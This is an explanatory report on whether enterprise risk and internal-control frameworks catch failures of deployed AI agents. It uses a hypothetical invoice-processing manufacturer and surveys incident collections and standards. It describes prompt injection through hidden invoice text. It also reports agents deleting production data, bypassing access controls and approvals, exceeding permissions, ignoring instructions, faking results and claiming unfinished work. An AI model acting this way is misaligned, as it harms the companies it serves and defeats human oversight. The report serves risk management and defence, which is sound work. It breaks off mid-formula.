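# Whether standard enterprise risk frameworks catch the failures of deployed AI agents

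## How companies control risk, and what AI agents change

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, scoring, treating and reporting risks to a company's objectives. Companies also run internal controls over daily work, divide responsibility for risk between departments, and check the suppliers they depend on. These practices developed around employees and conventional software, and companies now apply them to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a generative AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Because an agent behaves partly like an employee and partly like a program, it is unclear how many of its failures these practices will catch.

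### Enterprise risk management

Two texts set out the process. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) revises a framework that COSO first issued in 2004. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a US private-sector body funded by five accounting and auditing associations. *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, is the equivalent from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It offers guidelines only, and ISO does not allow companies to use it for certification.

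A hypothetical manufacturer receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month. Its risk management cycle begins with objectives, in this case to pay the right supplier the right amount on time. The board sets a risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it will accept in pursuing those objectives. It might tolerate small overpayments that the company can recover, but not payments to fraudsters. Staff then identify what could go wrong, such as a duplicate payment or a forged change of bank details, and score each risk, commonly by likelihood and impact. They record the results in a risk register, which lists every known risk with its owner, score and planned response. The company may accept a risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, reduce it with a control, or share it through insurance or a contract. Managers monitor the outcome, report to the board, and use what they learn in the next cycle.

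COSO adds a "portfolio view", in which the company considers its risks together, because a risk that starts in one department can cause damage in another. COSO also wanted to correct misunderstandings of its 2004 framework, including the idea that ERM amounts to an inventory of risks. The inventory still matters, because a risk that nobody identifies gets no score, no owner, and probably no control designed for it.

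### Internal control

Internal control is the part of ERM closest to the daily work. COSO's *Internal Control* (2013), which updates a framework from 1992, defines it as a process that the board, management and other staff carry out to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The process has five components:

- the control environment, meaning the standards, lines of authority and incentives that senior people establish
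- risk assessment
- control activities, which are the individual checks
- information and communication
- monitoring of whether the rest works

A control is any rule, check or technical limit meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. At the manufacturer, a payment system that rejects any invoice without a purchase order is a preventive control, and a bank reconciliation that turns up a payment nobody ordered is a detective control. COSO also expects companies to build in separation of duties, so that no single person or system can both carry out a task and approve it. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's new bank details should not be able to release the next payment to that supplier. If a company finds this separation impractical, COSO tells management to develop an alternative.

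"Reasonable assurance" does not require perfection, so one bad payment does not prove that the control system has failed. COSO's definition also stresses that internal control depends more on staff and what they do than on manuals and forms. Its control environment relies partly on performance measures and rewards. An AI agent also takes actions at the operating level, but a company cannot discipline it by cutting its bonus.

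### The three lines and the vendor review

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used a version of it, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, popularised the model in 2013. The current text, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026.

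Managers and operating staff form the first line. They own the risks and run the controls, so at the manufacturer this is the accounts payable department. Specialists in fields such as risk or compliance form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board an independent opinion on whether the other arrangements work. In its 2020 version of the model, the IIA says second-line staff remain part of management and are "never fully independent" of it. Only internal audit is independent of management, and it stays so by not giving assurance on activities it has recently run.

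The boundaries between the numbered lines are not clear-cut. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance commentator Norman Marks objects that the 2026 wording is broad enough to include finance, information security and arguably even production supervisors. This could become a practical problem with agents. If the security team both sets up an agent's access and advises on whether that access is safe, it is unclear who would challenge the set-up before audit reviews it.

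A vendor risk review is the set of checks a company makes on a supplier before and during a contract. US bank regulators jointly described the process in their June 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, lists the five stages as planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. Under the guidance, banks should look more closely at suppliers that support "critical" activities. The National Law Review summarises these as activities that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fell short, or significantly affect its customers, finances or operations. The guidance is written for banks, but the same stages would suit any careful purchase of software. Vendor review matters for agents because a company that rents an agent's underlying model from a supplier cannot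 inspect the model for itself.

### What an AI agent is

A chatbot produces text for a person, who decides what to do with it, so its mistakes do no harm until somebody relies on them. Rule-based automation acts without a person, but only follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) also draws this contrast. An agent acts without waiting for a person and works out the steps as it goes. The same model can run both a chatbot and an agent; the difference is in the tools and permissions that the company connects to it.

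Suppose the manufacturer, a hypothetical company with invented figures, has an AI agent process its 20,000 invoices a month. The agent reads the invoices, matches them to purchase orders, updates supplier records and releases payments under $5,000. Larger payments go to a person.

An invoice arrives as a scanned page, with a mistyped order number and a note that the supplier has changed banks. A rule-based program would find no matching order and put the invoice in a queue. If a clerk pasted the text into a chatbot, it would suggest the most likely order and leave the rest to the clerk. An AI agent may find that order, replace the bank details and send the money before anyone has looked at the invoice. This is usually the right result, and it is why the company bought the agent. But if a fraudster wrote the note, the agent would have sent the money to the fraudster.

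Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, draws the important boundary in much the same place. When a tool only drafts, the risk is mostly bad content, which existing review can often handle. Once the tool routes cases or triggers messages to customers, the company has to be able to explain who owned the decision and who could have intervened.

### Why older controls come under strain

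An AI agent given the same invoice twice may pay it the first time and query it the second, because a generative model typically produces its output by drawing on probabilities. Conventional software is repeatable, so a test passed today is good evidence of how it will behave tomorrow if nobody changes the program or its settings. An agent that passes a test may fail the same test on another run, so the company needs to know its error rate. If an agent mishandles one invoice in 200, with the errors scattered at random, a tester who checks 25 invoices will find no errors about 88 per cent of the time (0.995^25). A company that processes 20,000 invoices a month would still get roughly 100 of them wrong.

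Nobody writes down an AI agent's steps in advance, so managers can approve its goal, tools and limits, but not exactly how it will do the task. An agent told to clear a backlog of unmatched invoices might edit the purchase orders to match the invoices. That would be a no-attacker failure, meaning harm an agent causes while pursuing its assigned task, with nobody manipulating it. A clerk might be tempted to do the same, but would probably know it was wrong and that an auditor might ask about it.

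An agent can also repeat a mistake faster than a person can. Twenty thousand invoices a month is about 900 every working day. A clerk who misreads a supplier's new invoice layout may get a handful wrong before a colleague notices, but the agent can repeat the misreading on every invoice in that layout within minutes. Many detective controls run on a schedule, so an error can continue until the next check. If the manufacturer relies on a month-end reconciliation, those 100 mishandled invoices could cost it just under $500,000 in the worst case, where every payment is just below the $5,000 at which a person steps in and none can be recovered.

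The agent also needs credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. A company can supply them quickly by lending the agent an employee's account. Employees often have more access than a given task needs, and the company trusts them not to use the extra access. The agent gets the same access, but the company has no similar reason to trust it, and the system log may show only the employee's name. If the $5,000 payment limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, and the account it uses can release $50,000, no technical control stops the agent from exceeding the limit.

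Finally, the agent can change without anyone at the company touching it. Serine points out that controls tested in January may no longer fit the system in April if the supplier has updated the model. Under COSO's 2013 framework, management should already consider changes that could make its controls ineffective, so the idea is not new to ERM. But this change is harder to manage because another company makes it, on its own schedule. A new model version might read an ambiguous invoice differently in a way the supplier didn't intend and couldn't have included in a list of changes.

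None of these properties is new individually. People improvise, behave inconsistently and misuse access, and software is fast and changes when its suppliers update it. Companies have controls for both, but the controls for people depend on human speed and some fear of consequences, and the controls for software depend on repeatability, all of which agents lack. Serine still thinks the three lines model works, provided companies move it out of policy documents and into the process, with a named point at which the system stops and a person must decide. That may be right for some controls and wrong for others, so it makes sense to examine them one at a time.

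### Catching a failure and missing one

A control catches a failure if it prevents it or detects it early enough to limit the loss. Suppose the agent is about to send $4,800 to a fraudster's account. A payment system that blocks new bank details until someone has phoned the supplier prevents the loss. An alert the same afternoon, in time for the bank to recall the money, also catches the failure. A reconciliation three weeks later, when the money is gone, does not catch it, even if the staff do everything correctly. It may still help the company stop the next such payment. How quickly the company must detect a failure depends on the action. It can restore an overwritten supplier record from a backup weeks later, but a payment may be beyond recovery within hours.

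A failure can get through for any of three reasons, and one incident can illustrate them all. A fraudster sends the manufacturer an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace a supplier's bank details. No clerk would see the instruction, but the agent reads it, changes the details and pays. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads redirects what the agent does.

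- **Missing control.** Nothing in the framework the company follows calls for a safeguard against instructions hidden in incoming documents.
- **Unapplied control.** The framework calls for separation of duties, but the company gave the agent both the right to edit bank details and the right to release payments.
- **Ineffective control.** The company required a clerk to approve every change of bank details, and the clerk approved this one as quickly as the sixty before it.

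The established frameworks allow for these distinctions. COSO has evaluators determine whether each component of internal control is "present and functioning", which distinguishes a missing control from one that exists but does not work. ISO's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

The same loss can have more than one cause, and each needs a different fix. If a control is missing, someone has to revise the framework. If a company didn't apply a control, its management has to address that, and if the control was ineffective, someone has to redesign it. Only a missing control is clearly a fault of the framework. An unapplied control is mainly the company's fault, although if nearly every company neglects the same control, that control may demand more than companies can deliver.

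A framework should get credit for a control only where its text is specific enough for an auditor to find a company in breach. Otherwise, no control could be called missing, because one of the seventeen principles in COSO's 2013 framework, that a company should select and develop control activities, is general enough to cover any safeguard. "No account may both edit bank details and release payments" would meet this standard, while "Manage the risks of new technology" would not.

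## What the record of agent failures shows

The evidence on agent failures comes from a few collections that researchers and security companies have compiled from news stories, security advisories, bug reports and surveys. The collections count different things, and a headline total can be much smaller after excluding incidents with self-driving cars and researchers' demonstrations.

### Collections of incidents

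*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes what is probably the best documented of these collections. The curators searched 17 kinds of source, from incident databases to court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicate reports, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation from it. The curators also separated real harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from proof that harm was possible.

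| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in practice | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the registry's entries are therefore failures that researchers showed could happen. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

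The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent. Of these, 44 involve self-driving vehicles and other physical machines that do not run on generative AI, and in ten more the system did not itself take the harmful step. In the remaining 38, a generative AI agent acted, and 34 of those cases caused real harm. Counted the same way, observed attacks and misuse produced 44 harmful cases, some of them involving agents that the attackers ran themselves. So about two in five of the registry's 81 harmful actions by generative agents had no attacker behind them. This is less evidence of unprovoked damage than the full count of 92 suggests, but it is still too much for a company to treat agent risk as purely a matter of keeping attackers out.

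Testing often leaves out failures that involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a published test suite for agents, and found that all 1,054 of its cases contain an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database without being told to.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) screened 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to companies. They found no attacker in 188 of these. The largest group, 65 cases, involved the deletion of data or code, including the loss of a production database at PocketOS, a vendor of car-rental software. In almost all 65, a coding agent had direct access to a command line or code repository and could run destructive commands without anyone confirming them. Another 30 cases were service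 disruptions, 23 were hidden corruption such as fabricated records or faked test results, and 19 caused financial losses.

Cyera's three main categories total 218 cases, not the reported 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain whether some cases appear twice. Their chart shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, but the text gives 65 and 19. Some entries are hardly agent failures. For example, Halamish and Tokarev say that customer records at Sears Home Services were exposed through a publicly accessible database or interface. A language model first sorted the reports, and people reviewed the result. The total is best treated as rough, but deletions would still form a sizeable cluster even if many were miscounted.

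Cyera's count also jumps from December 2025, after 27 cases between January and November. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the increase to new coding tools that companies allowed to act unattended. They may well be right, but more users and more press interest would produce the same rise.

Two academics with a different source found a similar pattern. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started from 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, about AI coding tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work and rated 326 of them high or critical. One failure could carry several labels:

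- in 221 the agent ignored an explicit constraint or instruction
- in 134 it irreversibly destroyed data, code or system files
- in 100 it got round an access control
- in 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had

These are users' complaints about coding agents, and Cyera's cases also lean heavily towards coding. An agent that processes invoices has different tools and will have different accidents, but it will probably ignore instructions too. If the manufacturer's $5,000 payment limit exists only in its agent's written instructions, it is the same sort of constraint that coding agents ignored in those 221 cases.

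### Failures that involve several controls

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) examines how many kinds of control a single failure involves. It divides controls into four layers: limits on an individual agent, management of agents that interact, human supervision, and operations such as deployment, monitoring and rollback. The paper applies these layers to 62 incidents, mostly from the public AI Incident Database and from vendors' and researchers' own accounts.

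The primary layer is the earliest one that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked. In 52 of the 62 incidents, this was the layer of limits on the individual agent. At least one other layer also contributed in 51 of the 62. Of the 52 incidents that began with an individual agent, 36 also involved human supervision and 43 involved operations. If these counts are right, most failures get past several controls that could have stopped them, and a risk register that lists one control against each agent risk will poorly describe how losses happen.

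The evidence for the 51 is weak, however. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the features of each incident, and fixed rules assigned layers based on those features. Telukunta and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a model from another provider. The two models agreed fairly well on which incidents belonged and which layer came first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the 51 depends entirely on the additional layers, and the models barely agreed on those. The average overlap was 0.173, meaning that both models named only about one in six of the layers that either had named. Telukunta and colleagues were testing their own framework, and the first author settled the disagreements.

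Selection is also a problem, because an incident that became public has already got past whatever monitoring the company had. Someone classifying the incident can therefore usually find a reason to add the operations layer. To their credit, Telukunta and colleagues report that one of their predictions failed. They had expected a material share of incidents to start with interacting agents or human supervision, but only nine did.

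In their second study, they read the documentation of 22 products that companies can buy for running agents and marked each layer as fully, partly or not covered. Eleven products fully covered individual agents, nine covered operations and eight covered human supervision. None fully covered interacting agents, and only three did so in part. All seven products used to build and run agents fully covered human supervision, but only one of the 15 that filter or monitor agents did. A company that adds a filter and a monitoring tool to its agents may therefore still have no good way for a person to step in.

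The third study scored 35 publicly described deployments for maturity, and put every one in the lowest of five bands. This sounds worse than it is. Each deployment received a score from 0 to 1 on each layer, and Telukunta and colleagues combined them as follows:

maturity = 0.6 × (lowest layer score) + 0.4 × (average of the four)

No company had published evidence of controls over interacting agents, so every company's lowest layer score was zero. To reach the second band, which starts at 0.25, a company would have needed to average about 0.83 on the other three layers. On the study's scale, even 0.75 requires a company to run every type of control in a layer across all its agents, with regular drills. The study counted a control as missing if it found no public evidence of it, and companies have little reason to publish their controls. The 35 low scores mostly reflect the scoring rule and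 what companies disclose.

### What companies report about their own agents

Surveys can pick up incidents that never become public. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 445 IT and security professionals about their organisations. Of these, 53 per cent said agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 47 per cent reported a security incident involving an agent. Detection and response took five hours or longer for 58 per cent. The manufacturer's agent would process about 560 invoices in five hours, at a rate of 900 per eight-hour day.

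An agent can exceed its permissions without doing damage. Zenity, the security company that commissioned the survey, gives the example of a procurement agent that should only research suppliers but sends one a real request for a quote. In another example, a support agent that should only look up information starts to modify records. The first incident might require only an apologetic email, while the second could leave a company with wrong data about its customers. The 53 per cent figure covers both kinds of incident.

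Zenity also financed the survey and helped to write the questions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity's chief executive is quoted in it as saying that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure presumably includes everyone except the 8 per cent who said their agents never exceed their permissions, and "routine" overstates violations that happen only occasionally. The 8 per cent may be too high, since only 16 per cent were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

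Other surveys give different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), published five days after its earlier survey, found that 65 per cent of respondents had an agent-related incident in the past year, 18 points more than before. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65 per cent of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, rather than 53 per cent. Differences in wording, respondents and date could account for these gaps. All the surveys indicate that such problems are common, but none gives a reliable rate.

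### What the record cannot show

None of these collections includes a count of the agents that companies run, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The registry's 34 harmful failures with no attacker would be about one for every 300 agents if companies ran 10,000 agents over the period it covers, and about one for every 300,000 if they ran 10 million. The registry is therefore almost no help to a risk manager who has to score the likelihood of such a failure.

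The number of published incidents also depends on who publishes. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* warns on its public page that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. The share of those records with real harm rises from 24 to 31 per cent without that site, and to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources.

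Even published incidents are easy to miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and checked two public databases for entries with "agent" in the title. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both. If the databases were independent random samples, this overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, compared with the 30 they contain together. Both rely on published reports and probably include the same prominent stories, so the true number is likely higher.

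The companies involved in an incident sometimes fail to notice it. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The earliest case was in April, and Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) adds that the affected companies had not known either.

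METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives more reason for hope about detection. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs in any of them, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. But most of the cases come from METR's own tests and from AI developers' reports, where people were looking for misbehavior. METR also acknowledges that it cannot rule out worse incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

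The largest gap in the record concerns how well controls work. When a payment system blocks an agent's bad payment, the company has nothing to announce, so a control can look useless in the public record while it stops hundreds of errors a month. The bias can also make a control look better than it is. In the registry, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records on agents that needed a person's approval and 54 per cent of those on fully autonomous agents. This difference is not evidence that approvals prevent harm, because 23 of the 25 approval records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm whatever the agent's autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion about autonomy from these percentages.

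For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain nothing about whether a control held. No record in the registry includes the agent's level of access to its tools. Without these details, investigators usually can't tell whether a control was missing, unapplied or ineffective. One cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), is that public reports leave out sensitive material that investigators would need, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The company that had the incident may hold this material, so it could learn more from its own investigation than from the whole public record.

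Finally, much of the evidence comes from companies that sell products for securing agents, including Cyera, Zenity and the employer of Kumar and colleagues, who declare the conflict of interest. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) argues that existing security lists pay too little attention to failures with no attacker, and it is part of a product launch. Halamish and Tokarev recommend five controls and say these would have prevented most of their 344 cases, but they do not describe a test of this. The vendors' commercial interest is a better reason to doubt their percentages and proposed remedies than to doubt the incidents, since Al Hasan and Biswas independently found many of the same failures.

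### Six classes of failure

The record is more useful for working out how agents fail than how often. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of their records to ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Some of these risks, such as a compromised software component, are familiar and already have established controls. Grouping the rest by what a company's controls would have to stop, and adding one class missing from the list, gives six classes of failure.

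| Class | What happens | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action within granted rights | The agent does damage with access that the company meant it to have | It merges two supplier records that look like duplicates and wipes one supplier's payment history |
| Redirection by prompt injection | Text in material the agent reads changes what it does | A hidden line in an invoice makes it replace a supplier's bank details |
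| Overreach through credentials | The agent uses access that came with a credential but that the company never meant for the task | It releases $30,000 because the employee account it uses allows $50,000 |
| Plausible but wrong work | The result looks finished and correct, but is not | It marks a batch of invoices as matched without checking them |
| Changed behaviour after an update | The agent handles the same input differently after a change to its model, instructions or tools | It starts to read the day as the month and pays invoices on the wrong date |
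| Failures spreading between agents | One agent's error or corrupted message becomes another agent's input | A purchasing agent orders goods by mistake, and the invoice agent takes the order as proof that payment is due |

An incident can belong to several classes, just as 350 of the 451 records matched more than one OWASP risk. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval for changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. It overreached through its credentials, but tighter access would not necessarily have corrected its judgement about how to fix the bug.

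Whether a failure counts as overreach or as harm within granted rights depends on what the company intended, and sometimes nobody has written that down. In one of Cyera's cases, a user told Claude Code, a coding agent, to close a cryptocurrency position. The agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's accounts. The user had not approved the transfer, but the agent's access evidently allowed it. A company that doesn't record what each agent's access is for will have the same difficulty deciding whether its access rules failed or its agent made a bad choice within them.

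Plausible but wrong work can go unnoticed the longest. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Nothing had broken, so no error alert would have gone off.

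Of the types of failure considered here, changed behaviour after an update has the least support in the record. OWASP's list covers tampered updates but has no category for legitimate updates that change how an agent works. This type of failure is included because companies rent models that their suppliers can change. A company would also struggle to recognise such a failure without results from before the update to compare against.

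There is also little evidence of failures spreading between agents. Telukunta and colleagues gave interaction between agents as the primary cause in seven of their 62 incidents, and few companies yet run large groups of agents. The usual incident reports may also lack the details that would reveal these failures. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that security incident reports cover what agents read from and write to memory, which tasks they delegate, and what they communicate to each other. Without that information, an investigator who traces a wrong payment to an invoice agent may never learn that the mistake began with a purchasing agent.

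## What the main control frameworks say about agents

Companies and their auditors usually work from published control frameworks. Four bear most directly on agents: COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. If a framework omits one of the six classes of failure, a company that follows it closely may well lack a control for it.

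### COSO's agent profile

COSO published its guidance in February 2026. It keeps the five components and seventeen principles of the 2013 internal control framework, then divides the subject again by what the AI system does. There are eight of these capability types:

- extracting data
- transforming and combining data
- processing and reconciling transactions
- orchestrating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously
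- producing forecasts and judgements
- monitoring for anomalies
- retrieving and summarising information
- working with people, mostly through chat

COSO places agents under workflow orchestration. Its example is a system that pulls accounting data, runs the reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks and compiles the results for review.

Appendix B has a profile of each type, with its main risks, suggested controls and metrics. The agent type is titled "autonomous task execution" in the main text and "dynamic process management" in the appendix. The second title fits the profile better, because the profile is mostly about routing, meaning who gets which item of work.

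The profile lists four key risks. Routing rules may create separation-of-duties conflicts, faulty logic may misapply a policy, someone may change the routing configuration without approval, and staff may be unable to see why the system gave one item priority over another. Under the controls for these risks, each process has a steward, staff simulate routing changes before they go live, more than one person approves a configuration change, and someone audits where the work ended up.

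In COSO's example, an internal audit department uses generative AI to send workpapers (auditors' records of their tests and evidence) to reviewers with the right expertise. Someone has entered the wrong expertise, so a junior employee receives a control testing project. The steward then adds a second check for high-risk workpapers and those related to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting.

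Bad routing can do real harm. If the manufacturer's agent chose who approves each large invoice, it could ask the clerk who entered an invoice to approve its payment. But in the publicly reported deletions, the agents did the work themselves, and deleting a database is very different from misrouting a workpaper.

In COSO's agent profile, the closest risk to a harmful action within granted rights is a misapplied policy. The profile has no control for undoing what an agent has done, and none of COSO's guidance mentions an agent deleting data. Prompt injection appears in the profile for chat tools but not in the one for agents, where a hidden instruction could cause an agent to move money. The guidance lists fabricated output under forecasting and suppliers' model updates under data extraction. The agent profile covers separation-of-duties conflicts, but it doesn't cover the extra access that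 comes with a borrowed credential or the risk of one agent misleading another.

A company can make up for some of this by reading several profiles, as COSO expects it to. The manufacturer's agent also processes transactions, and the profile for transaction processing is much more useful. It calls for a validated confidence threshold below which the system may not post a transaction, a queue for exceptions, locked configurations, and periodic repetition of the reconciliation by hand. These controls would stop many misread invoices, but they might not stop a forged change of bank details on an invoice that otherwise matches its purchase order.

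COSO also gives three longer cases that combine capability types, but none includes workflow orchestration. In one, a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, and an AI system that estimates expenses stops recording them in the months without a bill. Month-end variance analysis, a detective control much older than generative AI, finds the omission. The accounts close late and need an adjustment the following month, which is tolerable for a bookkeeping error but would not be for a fraudulent payment.

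### What the rest of COSO's guidance adds

COSO's guidance should be judged on more than one profile. Under Principle 8, on fraud, COSO warns that agents bring authorisation risks, "excessive agency" and insecure interfaces. Under Principle 9, companies should reassess the risk when a supplier changes a model, before the change affects operations. Under Principle 10, controls should address risks including prompt injection, with human review in proportion to the risk. Principle 11 applies access restrictions, change management and separation of duties to models and their settings. Where the impact is significant, companies should also keep records detailed enough to support an investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs and model versions. COSO chose not to repeat its guidance on ordinary IT controls, which it says "remain necessary", and it describes the appendix's examples as "illustrative,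 not exhaustive".

This defence works well for supplier updates. An auditor could ask the manufacturer for its assessment of the last model update and find that there isn't one. In another of COSO's cases, a team finds through quarterly monitoring that a supplier's update has made a document reader less accurate, and reverses the update within 24 hours. But the manufacturer could process 60,000 invoices before a quarterly check. The defence also holds for prompt injection, at least in that a company could not claim COSO had never raised it.

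The framework is weaker on the other classes of failure. It mentions excessive agency once, in a passage about how people inside or outside the company might exploit it. That passage doesn't cover an agent that deletes a payment history during a cleanup, since no one has committed fraud. The access restrictions in Principle 11 govern who can alter the agent, not what the agent can access. Ordinary IT controls might fill that gap if the company treats the agent as a user whose access needs review.

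COSO calls the appendix "illustrative", but in the executive summary it also promises "minimum control expectations" for each capability type, and it suggests that companies use the appendix as a baseline for comparing their controls. A company could meet the baseline for agents without any control to stop an agent from deleting the company's supplier records.

COSO keeps its framework general and credits the framework's continued relevance partly to that flexibility. Regulators have made similar choices. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, for example, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. General wording means a company does not have to build another risk system for every new technology, but it also gives an auditor fewer specific requirements to check the company against.

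COSO suggests that companies may need to replace pass or fail with acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other measures, because a generative system will always make some errors. This would make breaches even harder to define. The manufacturer might accept one misread invoice in 200 if most are cheap to correct, but setting a tolerance for deleted supplier files would make little sense, since one deletion could cost more than months of misread invoices.

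### NIST's framework and its newer work on agents

The AI Risk Management Framework, which dates from January 2023 and is voluntary, divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as being safe, or secure and resilient. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that the functions describe what an organisation does, not how its AI system behaves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) says the framework also has no metrics or thresholds, and no concept of an agent's autonomy, actions or operating domain. The manufacturer could therefore work through all four functions without considering what happens if its agent merges the wrong two suppliers.

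NIST's Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, is more specific. Its twelve risk areas include confabulation (false content that a model states confidently) and information security, which covers prompt injection. But most of the twelve concern what a model produces, and the profile contains little about an agent's actions.

NIST's 2026 work on agents is in separate documents, many with "super intelligence" or "SI" in the title. The US government now uses these terms for AI in general, as the OCC explains, without implying a more advanced kind.

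*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is the document that most closely matches the failures in the public record. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so prompt injection does not count. The agencies therefore treat failures with no attacker as a separate problem, and they give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. Their controls include least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. They also advise organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

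If the manufacturer's agent released $30,000 despite its $5,000 limit, that would fit the definition. If it erased a payment history by merging two records it was authorised to merge, whether that fit would depend on how broadly an "implicit" policy is interpreted. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They add only that the practices "may also apply to deployers", so a manufacturer's risk manager has little reason to consult them.

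The other NIST documents are further from giving a company something to comply with. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, which NIST (2026) says now focuses on agents. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. Because the taxonomy is of attacks, it leaves out accidents by design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, but lists an update of NIST's incident response guidelines as future work. None of these documents is binding, although the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence supervisors' expectations and procurement standards.

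The Cloud Security Alliance, not NIST, published an "Agentic Profile" of NIST's framework. It adds levels of autonomy, risks from tool use, and accountability when agents delegate to each other.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the only one of the four texts that a company can be certified against. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. The controls in its Annex A cover areas such as internal organisation, impact assessment and data. An accredited auditor checks that the company has such a system and that the company keeps reviewing and correcting it.

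The manufacturer could earn the certificate even though its invoice agent's account can release $50,000. The auditor would see an AI policy, a named owner for the agent, an impact assessment and the minutes of regular reviews. The auditor might discover what the account can release while sampling records, but certification does not require anyone to test it. Hsu and colleagues write that certification is not a claim about how any particular agent behaves.

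They propose a document that would make one, the Agent Reliability Profile, for each agent as a company has actually set it up. Its scope is:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

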